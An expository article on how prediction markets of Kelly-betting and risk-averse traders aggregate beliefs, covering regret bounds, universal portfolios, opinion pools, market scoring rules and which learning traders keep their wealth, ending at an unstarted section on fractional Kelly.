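
With a trader for every possible belief between 0 and 1, each trader's starting share is zero and ln(1/w_i) is infinite. The market still comes close to the best of them, because traders with similar beliefs do almost as well. After T rounds, those within about 1/√T of the best belief have given the outcomes a comparable probability. If the starting wealth is evenly spread, this group began with roughly 1/√T of it. Treating the group as one trader gives a regret of about half of ln T. With S possible outcomes, a belief consists of S − 1 free numbers, and each adds the same amount, so the total is about

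((S − 1)/2) × ln T.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 stubborn traders with close to an even spread of beliefs. The first 15 outcomes included 10 successes. With an exactly even spread, the market's prices give that sequence a probability of 1 in 48,048, while a trader who always put the chance of success at 2/3 gave it about 1 in 14,013. The market's regret is the natural logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, or 1.23 nats. The bound for 100 traders with equal starting wealth is 4.6 nats.

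When starting wealth is spread evenly across beliefs and each round has two possible outcomes, the largest possible gap between the market and its best trader after T rounds is ln(T + 1). The gap is this large when every round has the same outcome. Giving more starting wealth to traders with beliefs near 0 and 1 reduces this maximum. *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) states a bound of ½ ln(T + 1) + ln 2 for a suitable starting distribution. Over 10,000 rounds, this lowers the bound from 9.2 to 5.3 nats.

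The information theorist Thomas Cover applied the same idea to ordinary shares in 1991. An investor can keep a fixed fraction of their wealth in each of several shares by rebalancing every day, but the best fractions are known only in hindsight. Cover's universal portfolio divides the starting money among all possible choices of fractions and lets each part grow separately, so its final wealth is the average of what the full starting sum would have grown to under each choice.

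Share prices can move in any combination, but Orabona's version of the proof shows that the worst case arises when only one share has any value at the end of each day, which makes the shares state securities. *On Universal Portfolios with Continuous Side Information* (2022) calls this link between investing and forecasting under log loss Cover's key observation.

For three assets, the bound in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) implies that after T periods the universal portfolio has at least 1/(2T + 1) of the wealth of the best fixed division. This is a weak guarantee for an investor, because after 10,000 trading days, or about forty years, it still allows a shortfall of 0.1 per cent a day, which is more than shares usually earn. The actual shortfall should be much smaller, because the worst case requires shares to become worthless overnight in a way that real shares don't.

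The starting distribution can also favour the case in which the bets are fair. *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (2026) gives much of the starting wealth to bettors who stake almost nothing. If the bets are fair, the regret against the best fixed bet almost surely grows only as ln ln T. The worst-case regret is still of order ln T.

### The same equation in evolutionary biology

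Biologists use the discrete replicator equation to describe natural selection in a large population of competing types. A type's share of the next generation is

new share = old share × fitness / mean fitness,

where fitness is the average number of descendants an individual leaves. If we replace each type with a trader and its fitness with the probability she gave to the outcome, the mean fitness is the market price, and the equation becomes the formula for wealth shares. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, independently pointed out that Bayes' rule has this form.

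In biology, a type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are, so a rare type may prosper just because it is rare. Bayes' rule is a special case in which the types' relative fitness doesn't depend on how common they are. Among log-utility traders with fixed beliefs, a "yes" multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's by 6 however much money either has.

Shalizi describes Bayesian updating as selection without variation in a changing environment. Without mutation, the process can't produce a hypothesis that was absent at the start, just as a market of stubborn traders can't produce a new belief. He also mentions that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane measured the intensity of selection by the logarithm of the growth in the most favoured type's share. In a market, this equals the regret against the best trader. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in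 Bimatrix Games* (2026) presents a model of learning in games in which the replicator equation itself performs the Bayesian update.

### What the bound does not promise

A market can match its best trader and still forecast badly. If a coin is fair and every trader gives heads a probability of at least 0.9, the price of heads is never below 0.9. The market's average log loss is then at least 1.20 nats per toss, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of one half.

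The bound also doesn't guarantee that an accurate trader will soon have much effect on the price. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and the only trader who knows this starts with a millionth of the wealth, while everyone else believes the coin is fair. Her log wealth gains on theirs by an average of 0.020 nats a toss, but she starts 13.8 nats behind, so she needs about 690 tosses on average to own half the wealth. Until then, the price remains closer to the others' belief than to hers. If the best trader changes from time to time, a trader who becomes the best later may have to recover from a similar disadvantage.

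Even when the market matches its best trader, it can do worse than a fixed average of the traders' beliefs. Suppose two traders start with equal wealth, and one always gives heads a probability of 0.9 while the other always gives it 0.1. If the tosses alternate, starting with heads, each trader's log loss averages 1.20 nats a toss. A forecaster who always gave the plain average of their beliefs, 0.5, would lose only 0.69. The market's price also starts at 0.5, but the first head shifts wealth to the trader who favors heads and raises the price to 0.82, just before a tail. The tail makes their wealth equal again, and the cycle repeats. Over each pair of tosses the market loses exactly as much as either trader, so its regret against its best trader returns to zero, while its regret against the plain average grows by an average of 0.51 nats a toss.

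Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019) explain in *Soft-Bayes* that a Bayesian has no reason to match the best fixed mixture of her hypotheses, because that mixture is not itself one of them. They show that slower updating can make regret against the mixture grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Traders who bet only part of the Kelly stake update more slowly in this way.

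## What do prices average when traders or market rules differ?

Ann and Ben have 50 dollars each. Ann puts the probability of an event at 0.6, and Ben puts it at 0.1. Because they both have log utility, they set a price of 0.35, the average of their beliefs. With other attitudes to risk, they could set a price as low as 0.29 or as high as 0.50. An organiser who sets the prices, instead of only matching buyers with sellers, can also move them away from the average belief.

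### Three prices from the same beliefs

In statistics, an opinion pool is a rule for combining several people's probabilities into one. The linear pool takes the weighted arithmetic average of those probabilities, which is the price that log-utility traders set.

Suppose instead that Ann and Ben have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which means that becoming richer or poorer doesn't change which gambles they accept. Their utility from wealth y is −exp(−cy), where c measures risk aversion and 1/c is their risk tolerance. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, show that a CARA trader with belief p who faces a price m buys

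(1/c) × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(m/(1 − m))]

securities. If Ann and Ben have the same risk tolerance, their trades cancel when the log odds of the price are the average of their own log odds. Ann's odds are 1.5 and Ben's are 1/9, so the odds at the market price are √(1.5 × 1/9), or 0.41, which is a probability of 0.29. This is the logarithmic pool, a weighted geometric average of the traders' probabilities, rescaled so that the outcomes add up to one.

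The weights are proportional to risk tolerance. If Ann's risk tolerance were three times Ben's, the price would be 0.44. Pennock and Wellman offer this as an answer to the old complaint that nobody can say what an expert's weight in an opinion pool means. In their market, a trader's weight measures how much risk she is willing to take, although traders who take more risk aren't necessarily better informed.

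Wealth doesn't appear in the demand formula, so a payout changes what Ann and Ben own but not what they bet next. If their beliefs stay fixed, the price of the next event will be 0.29 again, no matter how often one of them has been right.

Risk-neutral traders care only about expected wealth, so they stake everything they can at any favourable price. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, studied such traders with fixed budgets. Suppose Ann spends her 50 dollars on "yes" and Ben spends his 50 on "no". Half the money is on each side, so the price is 0.50, and it would be the same whether Ann's belief was 0.51 or 0.99. If they stake all their wealth and the event occurs, Ben loses everything, whereas Bayes' rule would leave him with a seventh of the total.

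Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale studied bettors of this kind in 1959 and, according to Pennock and Wellman, called some of the results pathological. If Ben's belief were 0.9 instead of 0.1, the price would be 0.60, the same as Ann's belief. Ben would put 50 dollars on "yes". Ann would consider both sides fair at that price and put 10 dollars on "yes" and 40 on "no". The price would be the same for any belief of Ben's above 0.6.

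All three prices correspond to values of gamma, a number that measures how cautious traders are. It applies to traders with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), who stake the same fraction of their wealth however rich they are. Log utility is the case where gamma equals 1. The table gives the price that Ann and Ben would set at different values of gamma.

| Gamma | Price |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 (nearly risk-neutral) | 0.50 |
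| 1/2 | 0.40 |
| 1 (log utility) | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| Very large | 0.29 |

### When does the price equal the mean belief?

He and Treich (2017) proved in *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* that when all traders have the same wealth and utility function, the price equals the mean belief for every distribution of beliefs only if utility is logarithmic.

Their proof considers traders who disagree slightly, with a mean belief of p. At a price of p, purchases by the traders above the mean cancel sales by those below it only if demand is a straight line in belief around that point. The curvature of demand there is proportional to

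(1 − 2p) × (P − 2A),

where A = −u″/u′ is the trader's absolute risk aversion and P = −u‴/u″ is what economists call her absolute prudence. For the curvature to be zero at every p, P must equal 2A at every level of wealth, and only logarithmic functions satisfy this equation.

The first factor is zero when p is 0.5. By symmetry, beliefs spread evenly around 0.5 give a price of 0.5 under any shared utility function that yields a single equilibrium. If beliefs are symmetric around another mean, the second factor determines the direction of the error. With gamma below 1, the price lies between the mean belief and 0.5, and with gamma above 1, it lies further from 0.5 than the mean does, as in Ann and Ben's table.

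He and Treich use the first case to explain the favourite-longshot bias, a pattern in betting markets in which favourites win more often than their prices imply and longshots win less often. The explanation depends on the distribution of beliefs being symmetric. In one of their examples without that symmetry, gamma is 1/2, three quarters of the traders put the event's probability at 0.1, and the rest put it at 0.9. The price is 0.272, below the mean belief of 0.30, so the longshot is underpriced, which is the opposite of the bias.

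With more than two outcomes, CARA traders can agree on the probability of one outcome and still set a different price for it. Suppose two CARA traders with equal risk tolerance both give the first of three horses a 0.4 chance of winning. One gives the other two horses 0.5 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.5. The first horse's price is then 0.47. Because the traders disagree about the other two horses, the geometric averages of their probabilities sum to less than 1, and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises all three. If the organiser replaces the other two securities with a single one for "any other horse", the first horse's price falls to 0.40. Log-utility traders would set 0.40 under either design.

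The logarithmic pool, however, follows Bayes' rule when public news arrives. Suppose that before they trade, Ann and Ben both learn something that is twice as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Their odds double, so their beliefs rise to 0.75 and 0.18. The odds at the CARA price double too, raising the price from 0.29 to 0.45. The log-utility price rises from 0.35 to only 0.47, whereas Bayes' rule would raise it to 0.52. He and Treich credit Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen with showing that prices can underreact in this way even under log utility.

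If Ann and Ben have already bet at 0.35 when the news arrives, the log-utility price does reach 0.52. The news raises the value of Ann's securities and lowers the value of Ben's, which gives her 59 per cent of the wealth and moves the average towards her belief. The log-utility price therefore follows Bayes' rule only if the traders bet before the evidence arrives.

### Manski's critique and the replies

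Manski asked what we can infer about traders' beliefs from a price alone. In his model of a large population of risk-neutral traders, the price equals the share of the money held by traders who think the event's probability is higher than the price. At a price of 0.40, traders with 40 per cent of the money put the probability above 0.40, and the rest put it lower.

This constrains the mean only loosely. If the first group is certain of the event and the second group's beliefs are just under 0.40, the mean is about 0.64. If the second group thinks the event impossible and the first group's beliefs are just over 0.40, the mean is about 0.16. In general, a price of m is compatible with any mean between m² and 2m − m². The range is widest at a price of 0.50, where it runs from 0.25 to 0.75.

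Two replies, written independently, kept the differences in belief but made the traders risk-averse. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, used values of gamma between 0.68 and 0.97, a range estimated in earlier empirical work. For five single-peaked distributions of beliefs, the price was within 0.8 cents of the mean belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz spread beliefs evenly over a range of ten percentage points and found that the price was typically within one percentage point of the mean, except with risk-neutral traders. Doubling the range widened the gap, but it remained small at ordinary levels of risk aversion. The gap was largest for events that were nearly certain or nearly impossible.

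Both replies assume that beliefs cluster. Wolfers and Zitzewitz acknowledge that their conclusion may fail when beliefs are very dispersed, especially if the distribution of beliefs has two peaks. Ann and Ben's beliefs are an example, which is why their price moves so much with gamma.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also looked at how dispersed beliefs are, using 1.4 million forecasts from a free contest on American football. Prices in a real-money market were close to the contestants' mean forecast. Where the two differed, prices were further from 50 cents, as a gamma above 1 predicts, and a gamma of 5 fitted best. But the contestants were not the market's traders. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also left out about 40 per cent of the contestants, who had often reported probabilities of 0 or 1, and they don't present the result as a robust measure of risk aversion.

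The Marginal Revolution post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) argued instead that the mean belief doesn't matter, because people value these markets for predicting events well. Manski had not disputed that they do. This is a fair defence of prediction markets, but the equivalence with Bayes' rule still requires the price to be the average belief.

In the final version of his paper, Manski accepted that log utility makes the price equal the budget-weighted mean of traders' beliefs, but concluded that in general the price depends jointly on their beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk. The replies are consistent with this, and show that the dependence is weak when traders are moderately risk-averse and their beliefs are not far apart.

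### When a bookmaker sets the price

Even with Kelly bettors on the other side, a bookmaker who wants a profit will usually not quote their average belief. Zhu, Soen and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning in Betting Markets*, consider a bookmaker with her own estimate g of the probability. If the prices of the two outcomes must add up to one, her expected profit is proportional to

(g − m) × (m − mean belief) / (m × (1 − m)),

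where m is the price of the event. She makes money only if m lies between her estimate and the bettors' mean belief. If she thinks Ann and Ben's event has an even chance, her best price is about 0.42.

If the prices can add up to more than one, the bookmaker can profit even when she agrees with the average bettor. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the bettors' mean belief and the bookmaker's estimate are both 0.5, but the bettors form two opposed camps. The most profitable prices are 0.71 for one outcome and 0.63 for the other. Competitors would probably undercut a margin this large, but the example shows that disagreement among bettors can be enough for her to profit. Rescaling the two prices to add up to one doesn't recover the mean belief, since it gives 0.53 for the first outcome.

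### A market maker that learns from trades

Some organisers will accept a loss in exchange for information. The economist Robin Hanson designed the logarithmic market scoring rule for them. It specifies an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell at prices set by a formula, so a trader doesn't have to wait for someone to take the other side. If the program has sold q_i securities for outcome i, the price of that outcome is

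exp(q_i/b) / (sum over all outcomes j of exp(q_j/b)).

The organiser chooses the number b. A larger b means that a purchase of a given size moves the price less.

With two outcomes and b set to 100 dollars, both prices start at 0.50. Buying "yes" securities raises their price, and Ann can move it to 0.60 by paying 22.31 dollars for about 40.5 of them. She gains 18.23 dollars if the event occurs and loses the 22.31 if it doesn't. A trader who moves the price of an outcome from m to m′ makes b × ln(m′/m) if that outcome occurs. When the profits of successive traders are added up, the intermediate prices cancel, so the total is b times the logarithm of the ratio of the final price to the first. The final price can't exceed 1, so if N outcomes all start at 1/N, the organiser can lose at most b ln N, which is 69.31 dollars here.

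Under this rule, a trader who thinks only about her current trade maximises her expected profit by moving the price all the way to her own belief (Chen and Vaughan, 2010, *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*). If Ann and Ben both traded like this and had enough money, the price would be the belief of whoever traded last, so the rule does not average beliefs by itself.

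CARA traders stop earlier, and the final price is again a logarithmic pool, but the program counts as an extra trader whose belief is the starting price and whose risk tolerance is b. If Ann and Ben each have a risk tolerance of half b, the price settles at 0.39 instead of 0.29. *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning* (2014) describes the same bias towards the starting price. A smaller b reduces this bias and limits the organiser's loss, but it makes each trade move the price further.

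The price formula has the same exponential form as the expert weights in Hedge, and Chen and Vaughan proved a theorem connecting the two. To run a learning algorithm with N experts, they use a hypothetical market with one outcome for each expert. Whenever an expert incurs a loss, someone sells the market maker a number of that expert's securities proportional to the loss, and the resulting prices equal Hedge's weights.

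The limit on the market maker's loss becomes a limit on regret. The market maker's loss is what it owes on the winning securities minus the money it has collected. In the imagined market, the amount owed corresponds to the best expert's total loss, and the amount collected corresponds approximately to the learner's. The approximation is good if prices change slowly. For losses between 0 and 1, this argument gives a regret of at most 2√(T ln N) after T rounds. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 526, compared with 186 from the direct analysis of Hedge.

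Chen and Vaughan extended the correspondence to every market maker whose prices come from a convex cost function. Each such market maker matches a version of "follow the regularised leader", an algorithm that chooses the weights that minimise past loss plus a penalty, which keeps the weights from changing abruptly. For Hanson's rule, the penalty is smallest when the weights are equal.

This is a different equivalence from the one between wealth and posteriors, although both involve a market and exponential weights.

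| | Market scoring rule | Log-utility traders |
|---|---|---|
| The weights belong to | Outcomes of one event | Traders |
| A weight is | A price | A wealth share |
| The weights change when | Someone trades | An event is decided |
| Before rescaling | Buying x securities multiplies that outcome's weight by exp(x/b) | The outcome multiplies each trader's weight by the probability she gave it |

Chen and Vaughan suggest that their result helps explain why prediction markets are accurate, but it supports this only indirectly. The market maker learns from trades made before anyone knows the outcome, so if the traders are misinformed, its prices will reflect their mistake. Unlike the regret bound for log-utility traders, the theorem doesn't show that the price will come close to the best trader's forecast.

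### Markets of computer programs

In machine-learning markets, the traders are computer programs that bet on their own forecasts. *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning* describes opinion pooling as a common setting for market models, including 2012 models by Barbu and Lay and by Storkey and colleagues. In its own example, ten agents start with the same uniform prior over outcomes. Each privately observes five samples, updates its beliefs and trades with a market maker that uses Hanson's rule. The final price is a logarithmic pool of the agents' beliefs, biased towards the starting price.

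Pooling of this kind combines the agents' beliefs but doesn't add up their evidence. Suppose the samples are coin tosses, every probability of heads is equally likely beforehand, and each of the ten agents sees four heads in five tosses. Each agent puts the chance of another head at 5/7, or 0.71. The linear and logarithmic pools both give 0.71 too, and a market maker that starts at 0.50 pulls the price lower. Someone who had seen all fifty tosses, with forty heads, would put the chance at 41/52, or 0.79.

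## Which traders keep their wealth when they learn too?

Most of the traders so far have held fixed beliefs, so the market's forecast changed only because wealth moved between them. Real traders also revise their forecasts, and their wealth still follows Bayes' rule when they do. But a trader whose forecasts become almost perfect can still lose nearly all her share of the wealth to someone who knew the right probabilities from the start.

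### A learner is a single hypothesis

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses by the probability each gave to everything that has happened. A trader who changes her forecasts also gives a probability to every sequence of outcomes, the product of her successive forecasts, so she counts as one hypothesis. Eva, for example, starts out thinking that a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads with probability 0.8. She gives heads a probability of 0.65 on the first toss and, after seeing heads, about 0.685 on the second. The product is 0.445, which is the average of the probabilities her two models give to two heads, 0.25 and 0.64.

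Eva therefore ends up with exactly as much money as if she had split her starting wealth between two stubborn traders, one for each model, and left them alone. A Bayesian's wealth is the average of what her models would have earned, weighted by her prior. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) use this fact in a proof in *Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*.

Suppose Eva has 60 dollars and Finn, who always believes the coin is fair, has 40. Their market has the same prices as one where stubborn believers in a fair coin have 70 dollars and stubborn believers in 0.8 have 30. In both markets, heads costs 59 cents at first and about 62 cents after one head. In Eva and Finn's market, about two thirds of that rise comes from Eva changing her mind and the rest from money passing from Finn to her. Each Bayesian trader's forecast is a mixture of models, and the market mixes those forecasts,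 so the market's forecast is also a mixture of models. The market's prior on a model is the average of the traders' priors on it, weighted by their wealth.

A crowd of traders who never learn can even keep pace with traders who always know the truth. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, considers an urn that starts with one white ball and one red. Each round's outcome is the colour of a ball drawn at random, which then goes back with another of the same colour. One group of traders sees the urn's contents before every draw. The other has one stubborn trader for each fixed probability of red between 0 and 1, and all of them are wrong because the contents keep changing. If the stubborn traders' starting wealth is evenly spread and everyone has log utility, neither group gains wealth relative to the other. After ten reds in fifteen draws, for example, the urn holds 11 red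 balls out of 17, and the crowd's wealth-weighted belief is also 11/17. If gamma is below 1 instead, the crowd saves more than the informed traders and drives them out of the market. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) similarly argues that selection among lineages whose behaviour never changes shifts the population just as Bayes' rule would.

### How fast does wealth move?

The ratio of two traders' wealth equals its starting value times the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. Statisticians call the second factor a likelihood ratio. Its logarithm changes in each round by the logarithm of one trader's forecast for the outcome divided by the other's. If the traders' beliefs are fixed and each outcome comes independently from the same distribution, the law of large numbers gives the long-run growth rate of the log ratio of trader n's wealth to trader m's:

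relative entropy from the truth to m's belief − relative entropy from the truth to n's belief.

Suppose Ann believes that an event has a probability of 0.6, and Ben believes 0.1. If they start with equal wealth, the market price is 0.35. Suppose that is also the true probability. Ann's belief is 0.127 nats from the truth and Ben's is 0.227, so her wealth relative to his grows by about 10.5 per cent per event. The price therefore drifts away from the true probability towards Ann's 0.6. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, a lecture on Blume and Easley's model, says that markets then "select the less wrong model".

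If the true probability were about 0.312, Ann and Ben would be equally wrong, and the log of their wealth ratio would be a random walk with no drift. Each would own almost everything at some times and almost nothing at others, and their shares would never settle.

Chance can outweigh the drift for a long time even when one trader is more accurate. In one of QuantEcon's simulations, two traders who were both wrong started with equal wealth, and the log of their wealth ratio drifted towards the more accurate trader by 0.208 nats a period. After 100 periods, drift alone would have left the less accurate trader with about a billionth of the other's wealth. Across 10,000 runs, the less accurate trader still had 8 per cent of the total on average, because she was lucky in some runs.

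### Who survives?

Easley and colleagues ask which kinds of learner survive in a market like this one. They measure regret against the best fixed forecast in hindsight. That benchmark is the same for both traders, so it cancels when we compare them:

ln(n's wealth / m's wealth) = starting value + m's regret − n's regret.

A trader therefore survives only if her regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some constant. The equation holds exactly after any number of rounds, so survival is a demanding standard. If one learner's regret is ln T and another's is 2 ln T, the second learner's wealth falls as 1/T relative to the first's, even though learning theorists would usually call both results excellent.

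Even a trader who knows the true probabilities has some regret. If a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads gives 57 heads in 100 tosses, a fixed forecast of 0.57 would have had 0.19 nats less log loss than the correct forecast. Easley and colleagues prove that the expected regret of this informed trader stays bounded. With S possible outcomes, it approaches (S − 1)/2 nats, which is half a nat for a coin.

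A Bayesian with a finite list of models that includes the truth does almost as well as the informed trader. Her regret exceeds the informed trader's by at most the logarithm of one over her prior on the true model, by the same argument that limits the market's regret against any one trader. If she starts with three equally likely models, she always has at least a third of the wealth of an informed trader who started equally rich, so she survives.

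Easley and colleagues simulated two such Bayesians in a market where one of two outcomes had a probability of 0.7. The first trader considered models that put this probability at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the second also considered 0.5. Each gave her models equal priors, so the first began with a third of her prior on the true model and the second with a quarter. Both traders' forecasts eventually came very close to 0.7, but the ratio of their wealth settled at 4 to 3. The second trader was left with about 43 per cent of the wealth and never recovered what she lost by considering one more wrong model.

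Another simulation set the three-model Bayesian against UCB, a learning algorithm that picks one candidate model in each round and favours those that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Both had the same three candidates, including the true model. The Bayesian drove UCB out of the market because UCB keeps losing wealth by trying inferior models.

### The cost of learning a probability

Few traders can narrow the possibilities to a short list that includes the exact truth. Suppose a Bayesian spreads her prior evenly over every probability of heads between 0 and 1. She forecasts exactly like a market whose wealth is spread evenly across traders holding each of those beliefs, so her regret is also about half of ln T. An informed trader's expected regret stays bounded, so her wealth relative to the informed trader's falls roughly as 1/√T. If her prior instead covered a finite list of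 models that included the truth, the weight on wrong models would shrink exponentially and her total extra loss would stay finite.

The table compares this learner with an informed trader who started with the same wealth. The coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and exactly 60 per cent of the tosses are heads.

| Tosses | Learner's total extra log loss | Extra loss per toss | Learner's wealth as a percentage of the informed trader's |
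|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 nats | 0.021 nats | 12% |
| 10,000 | 4.4 nats | 0.00044 nats | 1.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.7 nats | 0.0000067 nats | 0.12% |

The learner's average regret, the usual measure of success in learning theory, falls towards zero even as she loses nearly all her influence on the price. After 10,000 tosses, her forecast is typically within about half a percentage point of the truth, but if these two are the only traders, her share of the wealth has fallen from 50 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. This doesn't make the price less accurate as long as the coin stays the same, because the informed trader's forecast is better. If the coin changed, however, the learner would be better able to adapt but would have little money left to move the price.

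Traders lose more wealth while learning if they have more parameters to estimate. Massari puts the loss in log wealth from estimating k parameters at (k/2) ln t after t periods. In one of his examples, one Bayesian assumes that outcomes are independent and another allows each outcome to depend on the one before. If the outcomes really are independent, both learn the correct forecast, but the second has an extra parameter to estimate, and their share of wealth tends to zero. Blume and Easley had already found that which Bayesians survive in a market depends on the size of their parameter space. Massari notes that average accuracy doesn't show such differences, because ln t divided by t tends to zero.

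The same disadvantage applies to no-regret learners, whose average regret tends to zero whatever the outcomes. The best of these algorithms guarantee regret of order ln T. If a learner's regret actually grows at that rate, its share of wealth tends to zero against a Bayesian whose finite list of hypotheses includes the truth. But the published guarantees are upper limits, and Easley and colleagues leave open how much regret these algorithms typically have in a market. They also note that a standard no-regret algorithm, exponential weights over all possible forecasts with a learning rate of 1, is the same as Bayesian updating from an even prior. Survival in this comparison depends on how much each trader knew at the start.

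Survival depends on learning speed in this way only because wealth compounds. Easley and colleagues contrast their market with auctions and retail pricing, where models often add profits up rather than compound them. In those models, a slow learner can keep earning money in every period and survive.

### Bayesians who are slightly wrong

If none of a Bayesian's models is true, she becomes certain of the closest one, and her regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Easley and colleagues prove that her share of the wealth then goes to zero against any no-regret learner.

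In the simulation of this case, the true probability was again 0.7. The Bayesian considered 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, while her opponent, UCB, considered 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. Over the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held half the wealth about half of the time. In the second half of a million-round run, UCB held almost all the wealth almost all of the time. The comparison favours UCB because only UCB's candidates included the true probability. Once the Bayesian had settled on 0.8, a trader who always said 0.7 would have doubled his wealth relative to hers about every 25 rounds, so her early success shows how much wealth UCB loses by experimenting.

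A small error can take a long time to matter. A stubborn trader who believes that a fair coin has a 51 per cent chance of heads loses only 0.0002 nats a toss to someone who knows the truth. If she starts with the same wealth as a Bayesian who has three equally likely models, one of them true and the others far from it, she stays ahead for about 5,500 tosses on average. She stays ahead for roughly 20,000 against the learner with an even prior over all probabilities, and for 25 million against a learner whose regret grows as √T. For an error of size ε, Easley and colleagues bound these three times by multiples of 1/ε², 1/ε³ and 1/ε⁴, though the 1/ε³ bound is loose.

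Easley and colleagues also consider a Bayesian whose list includes the truth but who updates with a trembling hand. In each round, a coin flip decides whether she gives the new observation slightly too much weight and the old evidence slightly too little, or the reverse. The errors average to zero, but they compound. Increasing the weight of old evidence by 1 per cent and then reducing it by 1 per cent leaves 99.99 per cent of its original weight, so old evidence fades and her beliefs never converge. They conclude that her regret grows in proportion to T and that her share of wealth goes to zero against any learner who converges to the truth.

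The theorem doesn't establish how quickly this happens. With errors of 1 per cent, old evidence typically takes about 14,000 rounds to lose half its weight. If she is choosing between a true value of 0.7 and a false one of 0.8, she has hundreds of nats of evidence for 0.7 most of the time. She would nearly always be almost certain of the truth, and her loss per round could be far too small to notice.

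### Two attempts at a repair

Easley and colleagues propose two ways to make a Bayesian less fragile. In the first, she adds 1/t² to every model's weight after the update in round t and rescales the weights. No model's weight can then become exponentially small, so she recovers quickly if the process switches to another model on her list. With high probability her regret stays bounded if the process never changes, and is of order n ln T if it goes through n stretches with different probabilities. The method doesn't help if the true model is missing from her list.

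For that case they suggest a fallback. The trader bets as a Bayesian while simulating a no-regret algorithm, and she switches to the algorithm permanently if her results fall far enough behind its results. The threshold for switching grows slightly faster than √t, so she is unlikely to switch by mistake. Her expected regret stays bounded if the truth is on her list, and otherwise her regret is at most of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

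That second guarantee does little to protect her wealth. Suppose the Bayesian whose best model is 0.8 when the truth is 0.7 plans for a million rounds and has a fallback that forecasts almost perfectly. By the formula for the threshold, she would switch after about 560,000 rounds, when her wealth would already have fallen behind the fallback's by a factor with nearly 7,000 digits.

### When every trader's models are wrong

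If no trader has the right model, the price does not necessarily improve when individual traders learn more. Giachini, Mousavi and Ottaviani (2024), in *From zero-intelligence to Bayesian learning*, simulated Kelly bettors who each had two models of an event, one with too high a probability and one with too low. The bettors started by averaging their two models and updated on only the last n outcomes. They never learned if n was zero, and were ordinary Bayesians if n was unlimited.

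Giachini and colleagues ran markets of 50, 100 and 150 traders for 10,000 rounds each, with a true probability of 0.5. Prices were about equally accurate when traders had no memory and when they had full memory, and least accurate when they remembered about ten outcomes. Without memory, wealth moves to the trader whose two errors come closest to cancelling. With full memory, each trader settles on her better model, and wealth moves to the trader with the best one. Traders with short memories all keep reacting to noise, so there is no steady forecaster for wealth to move to.

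The exact numbers may be unreliable. Accuracy was lowest at a memory of about five outcomes when the true probability was 0.8, but between ten and twenty when it was 0.2. These results should have matched, because swapping the names of the two outcomes turns one case into the other. Giachini and colleagues also found that the pattern did not hold at a true probability of 0.95. They expect individual learning to stop mattering in very large markets, where some trader is almost exactly right whatever the length of memory.

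## What changes when traders bet only part of the Kelly stake?

Many gamblers who use Kelly's formula stake only a fixed fraction of the amount it gives, such as a half or a quarter. This is called fractional Kelly betting. If every trader in a market uses the same fraction, the price is still the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, but each payout moves their wealth shares only that fraction of the way to the Bayesian posterior. Wealth therefore takes longer to concentrate with a trader whose beliefs are right. If no trader is right, the slower movement can preserve a mixture of beliefs that forecasts better than any one of them.

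### A smaller stake is a more modest belief

Gamblers usually stake less than the full Kelly amount because full Kelly betting makes their wealth swing widely and because their beliefs may be wrong. If a bettor believes a coin has a 0.8 chance of heads when the true chance is 0.6, full Kelly betting at even money loses her wealth in the long run. At half Kelly she stakes 30 per cent of her wealth, and her log wealth grows by 0.015 nats a toss on average. A bettor who knew the true probability would lose only about a quarter of her growth rate by halving her stake.

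Beygelzimer and colleagues give a different interpretation. If a trader with belief p faces a price m and stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly amount, her stake is

λ × (p − m)/(1 − m) = (p′ − m)/(1 − m), where p′ = λp + (1 − λ)m.

She therefore bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose belief lies between hers and the price. When λ is 0, she accepts the price and doesn't bet. At half Kelly, Ann and Ben bet as if they had moved their beliefs halfway towards the price, which stays at 0.35.

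A weighted average of a trader's own estimate and the market price can be the right belief for a Bayesian. If Ann's estimate rests on 20 observations and she thinks the price reflects 80 others, she should give her own estimate a weight of λ = 20/100 = 0.2. This assumes that the market's evidence is separate from hers.

If traders choose different fractions, the price becomes

m = (sum of λ_i × w_i × p_i) / (sum of λ_i × w_i).

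A half-Kelly bettor with 50 dollars makes the same bets as a full Kelly bettor with 25 dollars, so she has half as much influence on the price. If Ann bets full Kelly and Ben half Kelly, the price rises from 0.35 to 0.43.

Fractional Kelly bettors resemble traders who are more cautious than log utility implies. In *Far from the Madding Crowd*, Bottazzi and Giachini (2016) derive the matching coefficient of relative risk aversion, gamma, and show that it depends on the price. At a price of 0.35, half Kelly corresponds to a gamma of about 2.0 for Ann and 2.6 for Ben. A fixed gamma of 2 would give a price of 0.32, whereas half Kelly leaves the price at Ann and Ben's average belief.

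### What slower updating costs, and what it buys
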